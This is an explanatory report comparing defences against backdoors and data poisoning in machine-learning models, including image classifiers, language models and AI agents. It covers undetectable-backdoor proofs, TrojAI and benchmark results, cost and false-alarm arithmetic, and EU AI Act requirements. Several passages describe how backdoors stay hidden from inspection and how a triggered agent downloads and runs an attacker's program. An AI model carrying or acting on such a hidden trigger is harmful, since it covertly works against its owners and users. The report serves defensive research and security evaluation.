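The task is artificial, and the theorem concerns adversarial inputs rather than poisoned models, because it assumes that the defender trained the model honestly. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether even the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer may be the attacker. Still, their result suggests that defenders of generative models should not assume that a way to fix bad answers will also identify the inputs that caused them.

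### How far the results reach trained networks

The signature backdoor is the easiest to apply to real models. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an implementation for image classifiers that worked as intended, although processing the signatures took considerable computation. The backdoor is a realistic concern for customers of an online service, who see only the model's answers, whereas a buyer with the model file has a better chance of noticing the extra component.

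The original white-box proofs are further from practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Modern networks have many layers, and training usually changes all of them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner little advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs.

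Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, with a backdoor that stays hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing time. The backdoor lets the attacker find, for any input, a very different one that gets almost the same output. The method requires a random first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, a tester's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. Keeping this bound near 1% would take roughly 10,000-fold compression.

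Other researchers have used obfuscation to hide backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical, partly because models without backdoors would also have to contain obfuscated circuits. Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, instead study pre-trained image classifiers, which are much closer to what people download. Their work makes it harder to dismiss undetectable backdoors as a problem only for simple networks.

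This doesn't contradict TrojAI's results, because its detectors were mostly tested on backdoors made by training on triggered examples. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that this kind of data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. Screening can therefore catch common attacks, but a clean scan cannot prove that a model from a skilled and determined supplier is safe.

The defences that avoid inspection are also limited. Averaging over nearby inputs already works on ordinary image networks, but only against small changes. The self-correction methods have much stronger guarantees, but few real tasks are known to have the structure they need. For instance, there is no obvious way to combine two random photographs of traffic signs and work out the label of a third. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.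 Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has usable structure of this kind.

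## The case for using both, and who is able to run which

Input checks can miss triggers, screening can miss backdoors, and a skilled attacker can make some backdoors practically impossible to find by inspection. Many security specialists therefore recommend defence in depth, which means using several defences at once so that an attack has to get past all of them.

In their final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to choose training data carefully, check where their models come from, filter inputs and monitor the model for unusual behaviour. For critical systems, they also want a dedicated team or certification body to test models before deployment.

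This advice is notable because it comes from TrojAI, which concentrated on screening. But the programme tested detection and cleaning in separate rounds, so the case for combining defences rests on the weaknesses of each one rather than on a measurement of how well they work together.

Microsoft gives similar advice about AI agents, which can run commands and open files. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the company's researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Microsoft recommends comparing a model's weights with the original, and limiting the damage in case that comparison misses a backdoor. Owners should give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its outgoing network traffic and have a person approve high-impact actions.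 These limits work even if nobody recognises the trigger. For example, blocking an agent's access to an attacker's server prevents it from downloading a program from there.

### A filter that feeds a repair

Reese and colleagues also sketch a system in which a test-time defence and an offline one help each other. A lightweight filter rejects suspicious inputs immediately, and a slower process then analyses them offline and corrects the model.

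Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of which carry a trigger. The filter catches 90 of these and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless inputs, or about 20,000. The slow process then has to examine only about 2% of the traffic. Inputs with triggers make up 0.45% of what it receives, compared with 0.01% of all inputs.

That share is still small, below even the 1% at which the test-time repair by Guan and colleagues reduced accuracy more. A repair based on the filter's rejects would therefore need another way to separate real triggers from false alarms. Reese and colleagues say they can envision the combination but do not report testing it.

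### When two checks miss the same attacks

Adding a second check helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on those same attacks:

- If the checks fail independently, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.
- If they miss the same attacks, 0.10 × 1.00 = 10%.

Backdoor defences often miss similar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues point out that researchers designed most defences for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. For example, STRIP did no better than chance against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. Such a trigger also violates the assumption behind searching for a small patch, so running both checks might give a defender little protection against it.

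Other pairs, such as fine-pruning and STRIP, look more complementary. Fine-pruning worked against the image-warping attack that defeated STRIP, but failed against a blended trigger of the general kind that STRIP caught. These results come from different models, and pruning might change how a backdoor responds to STRIP, so the two would need to be tested together.

Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same model. Vassilev and colleagues raise this concern about language models that screen other language models' inputs for malicious prompts, but the problem could be worse with backdoors. If a company builds both its assistant and its filter from one poisoned base model, the same trigger might affect both.

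The undetectability proofs also suggest that adding another inspection of the weights will not help against a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find. A defender would gain more from a different kind of defence, such as averaging over altered inputs or restricting what the model's output can do.

### What each defender can see

Few organisations can choose freely from all these layers, because their access to the model determines what they can run.

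| Defender | Training data | Weights | Inputs in use | Main options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model | Yes | Yes | Only if they also run it | Data filtering, safer training, screening, cleaning |
| Downloads open weights | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Screening, cleaning, all input checks |
| Buys access through an interface | No | No | Their own | Input checks that need only answers |
| Adapts a base model with an add-on | Their own additions | Add-on, and base if open | Yes | Filtering their own data, screening both parts, input checks |

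#### Training a model

People who train a model can remove poisoned samples before training. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the poisoning is subtle. The trainer can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each downloaded file and compare it with the hash that the dataset's publisher calculated from the original. If someone bought an expired web domain and altered a file hosted there, the hashes would differ.

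Trainers can also limit the influence of any poisoned samples that remain. One way is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one label and 30 for another. Each sample an attacker adds can affect only one model, so 19 added samples could not have changed the winner. This guarantee does not extend to the 500 poisoned images in the earlier example, which could reach all 100 models. With more parts, the vote would withstand more poisoned samples, but each model would have less data to learn from.

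A test-time check is especially useful to someone who still has the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces an attack detected in use back to the malicious training samples. The trainer can then remove those samples and look for their source. If another company runs the model, that company would have to send the input containing the trigger back to the trainer.

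Training a model in-house does not remove the need to check it afterwards. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker could alter the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Employees are also a risk. Reese and colleagues cite a report that a ByteDance intern sabotaged model training. A trainer who keeps a trusted copy of the weights can at least detect any later change by comparing the deployed file with that copy.

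#### Downloading open weights

A person who downloads a model can run every kind of screening, cleaning and input check described so far if they have enough clean data and computing power. They should first make sure they have the right model. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers used a misspelled name to show that people could be tricked into downloading a tampered model.

If the supplier says the model is a modified version of a known base, the buyer can also compare the two. Help Net Security explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Microsoft's implanted neurons greatly changed a few groups of weights. But the comparison requires a trustworthy original, and it cannot reveal a backdoor already in the base.

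Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents look for unusual changes. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental changes does not show that the agents would catch an attacker who had planned to evade them. Until Microsoft publishes these figures, a buyer has little basis for relying on the agents alone.

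#### Buying access through an interface

Customers of an online service cannot use tools that need the model files, such as Microsoft's scanner for language models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). For an image classifier, they can still use SCALE-UP, TeCo or TRIM, which need only the predicted labels. STRIP also needs the probabilities, and a service may have a good reason to withhold them. Vassilev and colleagues list withholding them among the ways to make prompt attacks on language models harder. A defence against prompt attacks can therefore make it harder for customers to check for poisoning.

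Reese and colleagues describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, a check for language models that uses ordinary prompts. It prompts the model to reason through the input step by step, then looks for inconsistencies between the reasoning and the answer. A backdoor should create such inconsistencies because it links the trigger to the attacker's output without valid reasoning. But the check relies on the suspect model's own reasoning, and an attacker might train the model to produce a convincing justification.

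Without its own input checks, a customer depends on the supplier's screening, which may not cover later tampering. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to private models on the Hugging Face platform, and that such weaknesses could let an attacker modify models. The customer's input checks would keep running after such a change. Customers can also restrict what the model's answers can trigger, which requires no access to the model.

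#### Adapting a base model

Many developers adapt a large model by training a small add-on instead of changing all its weights. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights **W** fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, **BA**. If **W** has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An add-on of rank 8 contains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

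The poison can arrive through the training data or the base model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can both lead to malicious code running on a user's machine. A developer who trains the add-on can filter their own data and adjust the training. Reese and colleagues mention one method for models that handle images and text. It varies the training inputs and discourages abnormal activations so that the model does not learn to depend on a trigger.

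None of this necessarily removes a backdoor from the base model, because backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The developer therefore needs to screen the base model too, which requires access to its weights.

Other developers download a ready-made add-on. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. If the add-on comes as a separate file, the developer can also run the model with and without it to see what it changes. A dormant backdoor will show up in this comparison only if one of the test inputs contains the trigger.

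### Scanning a file and testing a model

Anyone who downloads a model faces two risks, and "scan" can mean a check for either. Some file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, which an ordinary malware scanner may find. The model's weights can also contain a backdoor. A malware scanner can't tell these weights from normal ones, so finding the backdoor requires analysing the weights or testing the model's behaviour.

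Neither check can replace the other. A model with harmless weights may come in a file containing malicious code, which might run as soon as a tester loads the model to check its behaviour. The file scan should therefore come first, preferably on an isolated machine. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest.

Malicious files are a more established threat than backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that attackers have put models containing malicious code in a public repository. When TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on repository models, they found no coordinated backdoor attacks on widely deployed systems. That is mildly reassuring, but the detectors could have missed some.

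The distinction between malicious code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's behaviour matters even more for agents, because both can have the same effects. In one of Microsoft's examples, a change of date activates the backdoor, and the agent downloads and runs the attacker's program. The agent produces the command itself, so the model file needs no malicious code, and scanning the file for such code would not protect the model's owner.

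### What official guidance and EU law ask for

The US guidance by Vassilev and colleagues covers prevention, detection and response, but it is voluntary. For generative AI, they suggest checking downloaded training data against hashes to prevent some poisoning. They note that scanning model files for known vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks but is not enough to find poisoned weights. For poisoned weights, they list proposals to look for backdoors in the model's internal calculations and to detect and counteract triggers when they arrive. They also advise developers to treat the model as untrusted and design the surrounding system to limit the harm it can do.

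For predictive models such as classifiers, the guidance includes data filtering, trigger inversion and inspection before deployment, and poison forensics after an attack. It does not specify which combination organisations should use. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem, so following the guidance cannot guarantee a safe model.

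The European Union's AI Act will make some protection compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. *Article 15.5*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning of training data or of "pre-trained components used in training". That wording clearly covers a base model that a company adapts. It fits a finished model used unchanged less well, although the article also includes a general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs.

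The Act therefore calls for all three kinds of protection, but it does not specify whether a company should screen the model, check its inputs or do both. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the Act does little to indicate which measures are "appropriate". A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity may give more detail. Its scope, published in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats the Act's list of attacks, including both kinds of poisoning.

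These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that many would have started on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the requirements will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. These dates will apply even if the standards are late again. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities.

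## Which works better when both are tested on the same models?

Researchers usually test only one kind of defence, on poisoned models they built themselves. It is hard to compare the attack success rate after cleaning with an input check's AUC, because the two numbers come from different models and measure different things. A fair test would run both kinds of defence on the same poisoned models and count the same outcomes.

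Two evaluations come close to testing this, but neither shows that one kind of defence is better in general. In a TrojAI round from June 2024, a test-time method easily beat a cleaning method. In experiments that Abad and colleagues published in November 2025, two cleaning methods stopped far more attacks than two input filters did. Much of the difference between these results comes from which methods the researchers chose and how they counted successful attacks.

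### TrojAI's image mitigation round

The test set for this round contained 288 image classifiers, a known share of them poisoned, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The teams' software received each model without a label saying whether it was poisoned, and returned a repaired version. Teams could also add a step that checked or altered each input, which NIST then ran as part of the model. Cleaning methods and test-time defences could therefore compete for the same score, which TrojAI called fidelity:

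fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before,

where ASR is the attack success rate and accuracy means clean accuracy. Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%. The first factor is 76/95, or 0.8, and the second is 81/90, or 0.9, so the fidelity is 0.72. A clean model has no backdoor to weaken, so its first factor is set at 1 and only the loss of accuracy counts.

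The best-documented entry is Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), from the research institute SRI International. It works as follows:

1. Run the incoming image through the suspect model and record its activations.
2. Compare them with the activations for a set of reference images, 300 by default.
3. Either reject the image or replace its activations with corrected ones, from which the model produces its answer.

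Xian and colleagues also compare an input's activations with those of clean inputs, but they use a fixed formula, whereas PSMA uses a second, trained neural network. The SRI team trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, 144 of them poisoned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each model. Because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, they designed PSMA so that reordering the neurons or the reference images does not change its decision.

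Reese and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Attack success, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of their report gives the last score as 0.94 instead of 0.97, and the other columns suggest that 0.94 is right. If half the models were poisoned, and attack success and accuracy both started near 100%, PSMA with correction scores 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, on the poisoned models and 0.98 on the clean ones, for an average of 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.79 for rejection and 0.52 for pruning, which match the table.

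On these assumptions, a defender who did nothing would score 0.50, with 0 for every poisoned model and 1 for every clean one. Pruning was hardly better than doing nothing, because it roughly halved the clean models' accuracy. PSMA clearly worked well, but pruning was a weak baseline, and the comparison does not include stronger cleaning methods such as SEAM or ETF-FT.

Like TrojAI's weight-analysis classifiers, PSMA was trained on many similar models already labelled as clean or poisoned, which most defenders don't have. It also needed triggered images for the poisoned models, and it might miss triggers unlike those in its training data.

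The need for reference images is less of an obstacle. In a separate test on the earlier round's models, the rejecting version made the right decision 81% of the time with one reference image and 90% with 300. With the correcting version, attacks still succeeded 17.8% of the time when the reference images came from the model's own domain and 29.0% when they did not. The attack success rate was 25.7% when five of the 300 images were poisoned at the time of use.

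Correction beat rejection on every measure in this round, but it doesn't always. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a filter for pretrained image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other models to use. The filter rejected suspicious images and cut the success rates of two attacks to 4.53% and 3.00%, much lower than the rates under two methods that tried to purify the images. It also lost more clean accuracy than those methods because it rejected some harmless images. PSMA may have avoided this trade-off because it had learned from known attacks how to correct the activations.

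### The methods that Abad and colleagues compared

Abad and colleagues ran about 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They included defences from every stage, but four are most relevant to the choice between checking inputs and cleaning the model. SCALE-UP, which checks whether an image keeps its label when brightened, and BaDExpert are input filters. NAD and I-BAU clean the model.

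In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) copy the suspect model and gently train the copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy soon loses the ability to classify ordinary images but still responds to the trigger, so it becomes a "backdoor expert". They train a second copy on clean images with correct labels, which tends to weaken the backdoor and preserve normal classification.

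When an image arrives, the original model gives it a label. The filter then calculates

score = second copy's confidence in that label / backdoor expert's confidence in that label,

and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. Suppose the model labels a picture "dog". If the picture is clean, the second copy might give "dog" a probability of 0.90 and the expert 0.05, for a score of 18. If a trigger produced the label, the probabilities might be 0.10 and 0.95, for a score of about 0.1.

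Like BaDExpert, SEAM, the cleaning method based on forgetting, trains a model on wrong labels, but in SEAM this is meant to erase the backdoor. Both methods can work because the effect on the backdoor depends on the amount of training. BaDExpert uses small updates and stops while the backdoor is still intact.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) also begins by training a copy of the model, called the teacher, on a few clean images. The defender then trains the original model to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. The aim is to draw the original model's attention away from the trigger.

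I-BAU treats the unknown trigger as something to search for and train against. It looks for a single small change δ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model labels the altered images correctly. In symbols, it solves

min over θ of max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ),

where *L* is the model's loss on image *x* with correct label *y*, and δ has a size limit. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, explain that simply alternating between the two steps is unstable, because the search rarely finds the worst possible change. I-BAU therefore also estimates how δ would shift as the weights change. They warn that this estimate makes overfitting more likely.

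### What they found

The table compares Abad and colleagues' results at a 5% poisoning rate with those in BaDExpert's own paper. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Defence | Kind | Abad and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Abad and colleagues, ImageNet | Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Input filter | 78.0% / 61.2% | 87.1% / 19.0% | 16.9% / 77.6% |
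| BaDExpert | Input filter | 87.9% / 82.2% | 69.0% / 76.9% | 5.1% / 92.3% |
| NAD | Cleaning | 20.5% / 61.8% | 50.0% / 0.1% | 6.7% / 86.1% |
| I-BAU | Cleaning | 25.9% / 38.6% | 4.4% / 1.7% | – |

On CIFAR-100, the cleaning methods had much lower attack success rates, but they also reduced accuracy. Clean accuracy averaged about 75% across the attacks and architectures with no defence, about 62% with NAD and about 39% with I-BAU. Using the undefended averages as the "before" values gives a fidelity of roughly 0.6 for NAD and 0.3 for I-BAU. I-BAU stopped most of the attacks, but few owners would accept a model that had lost nearly half its accuracy.

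The filters also looked worse as the attacker poisoned more of the training data. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, attack success rose from 49% to 84% with SCALE-UP and from 67% to 99% with BaDExpert. With the cleaning methods NAD and I-BAU, it stayed between about 20% and 33%. More poisoned data usually strengthens a backdoor, and these two methods seem to have been less affected by that.

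On ImageNet, most of the defences either failed to stop attacks or ruined the model. NAD's accuracy of 0.1% is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate of 50% is probably a poor measure of the backdoor, because a ruined model may give every image the same label. The attack success rate is then 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so averaging over several such models can give 50%. I-BAU's low attack success rate is also poor evidence that the defence worked, given the collapse in accuracy described earlier.

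Metasift was the only defence that did well on ImageNet, where it cut attack success to 0.5% and kept accuracy at 71.1%. It picks out clean training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to about 12%.

### Why the filters' scores are hard to interpret

The two sets of results for BaDExpert differ so much that the choice of dataset is not the obvious explanation. Xie and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet, where attack success stayed below 5% and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. Two of those tests used BadNets and a blended trigger on a ResNet-18, a combination that Abad and colleagues also tested.

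The way each team counted probably explains part of the difference. Xie and colleagues count every input, treating a rejected triggered input as a failed attack and a rejected clean input as an error. Abad and colleagues attribute SCALE-UP's high attack success rate to the backdoor remaining active on samples that were not filtered out, which suggests that they measured attack success only on those samples.

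The attack success rate of a filtered model can change greatly depending on which inputs are counted. Suppose an attack works on 95% of triggered inputs without a filter, and a filter blocks 900 out of 1,000 of them. If the other 100 are typical, 95 of those attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 9.5% if all 1,000 inputs count, but 95% if only the 100 that passed the filter count. The second figure is the same as the rate without a filter, so it hides the effect of blocking 90% of the triggered inputs.

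BaDExpert's averages fit this explanation. Across all poisoning rates on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was about 82% with BaDExpert and about 74% with no defence, while clean accuracy was about 81% with it and 75% without. A filter that only rejects inputs can increase either number only if rejected inputs are left out of the calculation. This is not proof, because some experiments failed and the averages may cover slightly different sets of runs.

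Cleaning methods do not have this problem, since a cleaned model answers every input. A fair comparison between them and a filter requires knowing what share of all triggered inputs got past the filter and fooled the model. Abad and colleagues' conclusion that BaDExpert is ineffective stands if it blocked few triggered inputs, but if it blocked most of them, it may have done better than NAD.

Abad and colleagues kept the default settings for every defence, which may also have made the filters less effective, because a default threshold that suits ten classes may not suit 100. But the defaults may be closer to real use than the carefully chosen settings in a method's own paper. The results also depend partly on chance. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

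The CIFAR-10 results of Xie and colleagues avoid the counting problem and slightly favour the filter BaDExpert over the cleaning method NAD. Averaged over 12 attacks, BaDExpert left slightly fewer successful attacks and kept six more percentage points of accuracy. The average figures correspond to a fidelity of about 0.94 for BaDExpert, 0.86 for NAD, 0.69 for SCALE-UP, another filter, and 0.3 for fine-pruning, another cleaning method. Fidelity differed more within each kind of defence than between the best of each.

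### Whether better cleaning methods would change the result

NAD and I-BAU are only two of many cleaning methods, and a much larger evaluation suggests that they are not the strongest. Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments on 16 cleaning methods, using eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates. They did not include any test-time defences, so their results do not show whether cleaning or test-time defence works better, but they help to show how representative NAD and I-BAU are of cleaning methods.

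The researchers compared newer methods with two from 2018, fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning on clean data. None of the newer pruning methods had a better median result than fine-pruning. NAD did about as well as plain fine-tuning, and I-BAU did worse on all three measures. The only methods that clearly reduced attack success compared with fine-tuning were FT-SAM, a modified form of fine-tuning, and SAU, which trains the model on altered images much as I-BAU does. Both lost somewhat more accuracy than fine-tuning. Cleaning might therefore compare more favourably with BaDExpert if the comparison used FT-SAM and SAU instead of NAD.

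Dunnett and colleagues also measured whether the cleaned model labels triggered images correctly, which attack success rates don't capture. Suppose a poisoned model reads a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, and after cleaning reads it as a yield sign. The attack has failed, but the car still may not stop. Even SAU and FT-SAM did poorly on this measure. A filter that rejects the image does not supply the right label either, although it at least warns that something is wrong. Methods that correct the answer, like the second version of PSMA, are therefore more attractive than attack success rates alone would suggest.

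The usual score can also overstate how well cleaning works, because researchers normally test a cleaned model with the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that NAD cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 7% and 10%, but an attack that searched for other patterns with the same effect still succeeded 63–85% of the time. The paper argues that filters built to recognise a particular trigger would miss these alternatives too. As in the experiments by Min and colleagues, some of the new patterns may be ordinary adversarial inputs, but the model's owner would be exposed to attack either way.

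### Newer comparisons

No broad benchmark of both kinds of defence on image classifiers seems to have appeared in 2026, but researchers have begun to compare them on other types of model. *TimeGuard* (2026) studies defences from across the life cycle of time-series forecasting models, and *When the World Lies* tests both repair and input filtering on poisoned world models.

The most direct comparison is in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, from October 2026. For each attack, the researchers tested their cleaning method, OrthoPurify, and two test-time defences, PurMM and CleanSight, on the same poisoned copy of LLaVA, with the same 512 photographs and triggers. Against the TrojVLM attack, OrthoPurify removed the backdoor, while the attack still succeeded 50.0% of the time with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight.

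Cleaning clearly worked better in that comparison, and the conditions were well matched, but the researchers were testing their own method against other methods on default settings. Xie and colleagues, who found that the filter worked better, were also testing their own method. Abad and colleagues were not proposing a new defence, so their low scores for the filters are harder to dismiss, although they seem to have counted successful attacks in a way that puts filters at a disadvantage.

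## What do the checks cost, and how often do they raise false alarms?

A defender usually screens a model once, before deployment, but has to run an input check every time someone uses the model. Screening is therefore likely to take less computation overall for a busy service, and input checks less for a model that handles few inputs.

### When an input check overtakes the cost of screening

As an illustration, suppose an inspector uses trigger inversion on a model with ten labels, taking 1,000 search steps per label and using 512 images at each step. That makes 10 × 1,000 × 512 = 5.12 million evaluations. Each evaluation needs a forward pass, which runs one image through the model, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the candidate trigger. If a backward pass takes twice as much computing work as a forward pass, the search is equivalent to 15.36 million forward passes.

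STRIP with 100 overlays adds 100 forward passes to every input. Its total computation exceeds that of the search after about 154,000 inputs (15.36 million/100). The table shows the same calculation for two other checks.

| Check | Extra passes per input | Inputs to break even | Time at 1,000 inputs a day | Time at a million inputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, 100 overlays | 100 | 154,000 | 5 months | 3.7 hours |
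| TeCo, 15 corruptions at 5 levels | 75 | 205,000 | 7 months | 4.9 hours |
| SCALE-UP, 5 brightened copies | 5 | 3.1 million | 8.4 years | 3.1 days |

With 250 labels instead of ten, inversion takes 25 times as many passes, and STRIP would need more passes than inversion only after 3.8 million inputs. The owner should also inspect the model again after each update, which adds to inversion's total. A clinic that updates its model every month and runs 100,000 images through it between updates would need 15.36 million passes a month for inversion but only 10 million for STRIP.

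Scanning a model's weights can take a millisecond, which is less time than checking a handful of inputs takes, although someone may first have to train a classifier on many other models.

The calculation also treats all passes alike, although users have to wait only for those of an input check.

### Measured running times

*TimeGuard* has some of the clearest measurements of input checks. It adapts three checks designed for image classifiers to models that forecast traffic, weather and electricity data, then times them on 200 samples. The table shows the range across the three datasets, with each figure averaged over three models.

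| Check | Seconds for 200 samples | Multiple of the undefended time | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3–2.5 | 1 | – |
| IBD-PSC | 9.7–9.9 | about 4 | 0.32–0.49 |
| TeCo | 25–38 | 11–15 | 0.48–0.61 |
| STRIP | 198–278 | 85–111 | 0.30–0.52 |

STRIP added between 1 and 1.4 seconds to each forecast. Most of the AUCs were close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and a few were well below it. The researchers partly attribute this to attackers being able to alter only some of the data series in a forecast, which weakens the signal that a check looks for. The detection scores are therefore a poor guide to how these checks perform on image classifiers, where they have done much better. The running times are more likely to carry over, since they depend mainly on how many extra calculations each check needs.

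Even the running time of a single check can vary widely. *MISA* (2021) reports that STRIP took only 1.32 times as long as ordinary use. The number of overlays could explain much of this variation, as could running the copies together in a batch. The paper's own check, which calculates how much each part of an image contributed to the answer, took about 91 times as long as ordinary use.

Batching can reduce the wait. In *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which presents an input check for language models, an eight-billion-parameter model took 2.78 seconds to produce ten outputs one after another, but 0.67 seconds to produce them as a batch. The ten outputs came from the same prompt, so they could share some of the computation.

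Other methods save time only when many inputs arrive together. *BDFirewall* (2025) compares three methods that remove possible triggers from images. One of them, ZIP, took 7.49 seconds for a single image, while BDFirewall itself took 0.12 seconds. ZIP did well on large batches because its software packs 64 small images into one large one. That could help with a photo archive, but not with a traffic camera that needs an immediate answer.

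Times for trigger inversion vary just as much. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse took 2.3 seconds per sample on handwritten digits, 75 seconds on traffic signs and 250 seconds on photographs of faces. Another inversion method, MESA, took 55 minutes on the faces. The estimate given earlier for Neural Cleanse, more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, is for a full inspection, which searches over many images at once. A buyer therefore cannot use the shorter times to estimate how long a full inspection will take.

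Cleaning can be quick. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes a method that removes a backdoor from an image generator in about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor. By comparison, UFID, an input check for image generators, typically produces four images for each prompt. If each image took three seconds, the three extra images would add nine seconds per prompt, so checking 20 prompts would take about as long as the cleaning. However, the cleaning method starts from a suspicious sample that a detector has already found, so the owner still has to run a detector.

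Abad and colleagues found running times in only about 5% of the 183 papers they reviewed. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Three methods failed to finish some runs within 10 hours: Compatibility Clustering and AIBD, which are offline methods, and PDB, which works during training. Only AIBD is meant for finished models.

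Some defences took longer on clean models than on poisoned ones, possibly because they kept searching when they found nothing. A buyer who expects most models to be clean should therefore ask how long a method takes on clean ones.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The number of false alarms depends on both the detector and how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, ten of which carry a trigger. Its filter catches 95% of triggered inputs and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate Gao and colleagues preset when testing STRIP. Each day the filter flags nine or ten triggered inputs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

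In general, if a share π of items are poisoned or triggered, and a detector has a true-positive rate *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

For the service, this is about 0.095%, or one real attack in every 1,050 alarms. If staff spent a minute on each alarm, the service would need 21 people working eight hours a day to find nine or ten attacks. Some filters would do worse. MISA's false-positive rate was about 14% or 15%, depending on the type of trigger, which would mean around 150,000 false alarms a day.

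For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless input in 100,000. A defender would struggle to confirm a rate that low. Xian and colleagues' guarantee needs about 18,500 clean inputs for a limit of 1%, and each tenfold reduction in the limit requires a hundred times as many. A limit of 0.001% would take about 18 billion.

Suppose a company screens 200 models, ten of them poisoned, with a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses this false-positive rate to compare scanners such as Neural Cleanse and K-Arm.) The company gets nine true alarms and nine or ten false ones, so about half of its alarms are real.

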